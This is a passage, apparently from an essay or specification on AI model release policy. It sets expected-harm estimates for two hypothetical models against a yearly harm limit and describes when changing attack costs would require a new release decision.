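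Estimating harm can show how much this depends on guesses. If each successful attack does $200,000 of damage, each novice who makes one attempt with B adds $58,000 of expected harm, and each novice who makes one with A adds $6,000. With a limit of $25 million a year, B would be acceptable only if fewer than about 430 novices a year used it to attack, while A would be acceptable up to about 4,200. Nobody knows how many novices would attack, but the developer can see how large the number would have to be to change the decision.

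The decision to release A is the less secure of the two. It depends on novices spending no more than $300, but a novice with $3,000 could buy a full attempt and might succeed up to 40% of the time. It also depends on well-funded criminals already being able to hire professionals at the usual rate. If few professionals will work for them, A adds more harm than its cost suggests. The specification should therefore require a new decision when prices change. If the cost of an attempt with A fell below $800, a success would cost less than $2,000, and the developer would have to restrict A even though its human rank had not changed.
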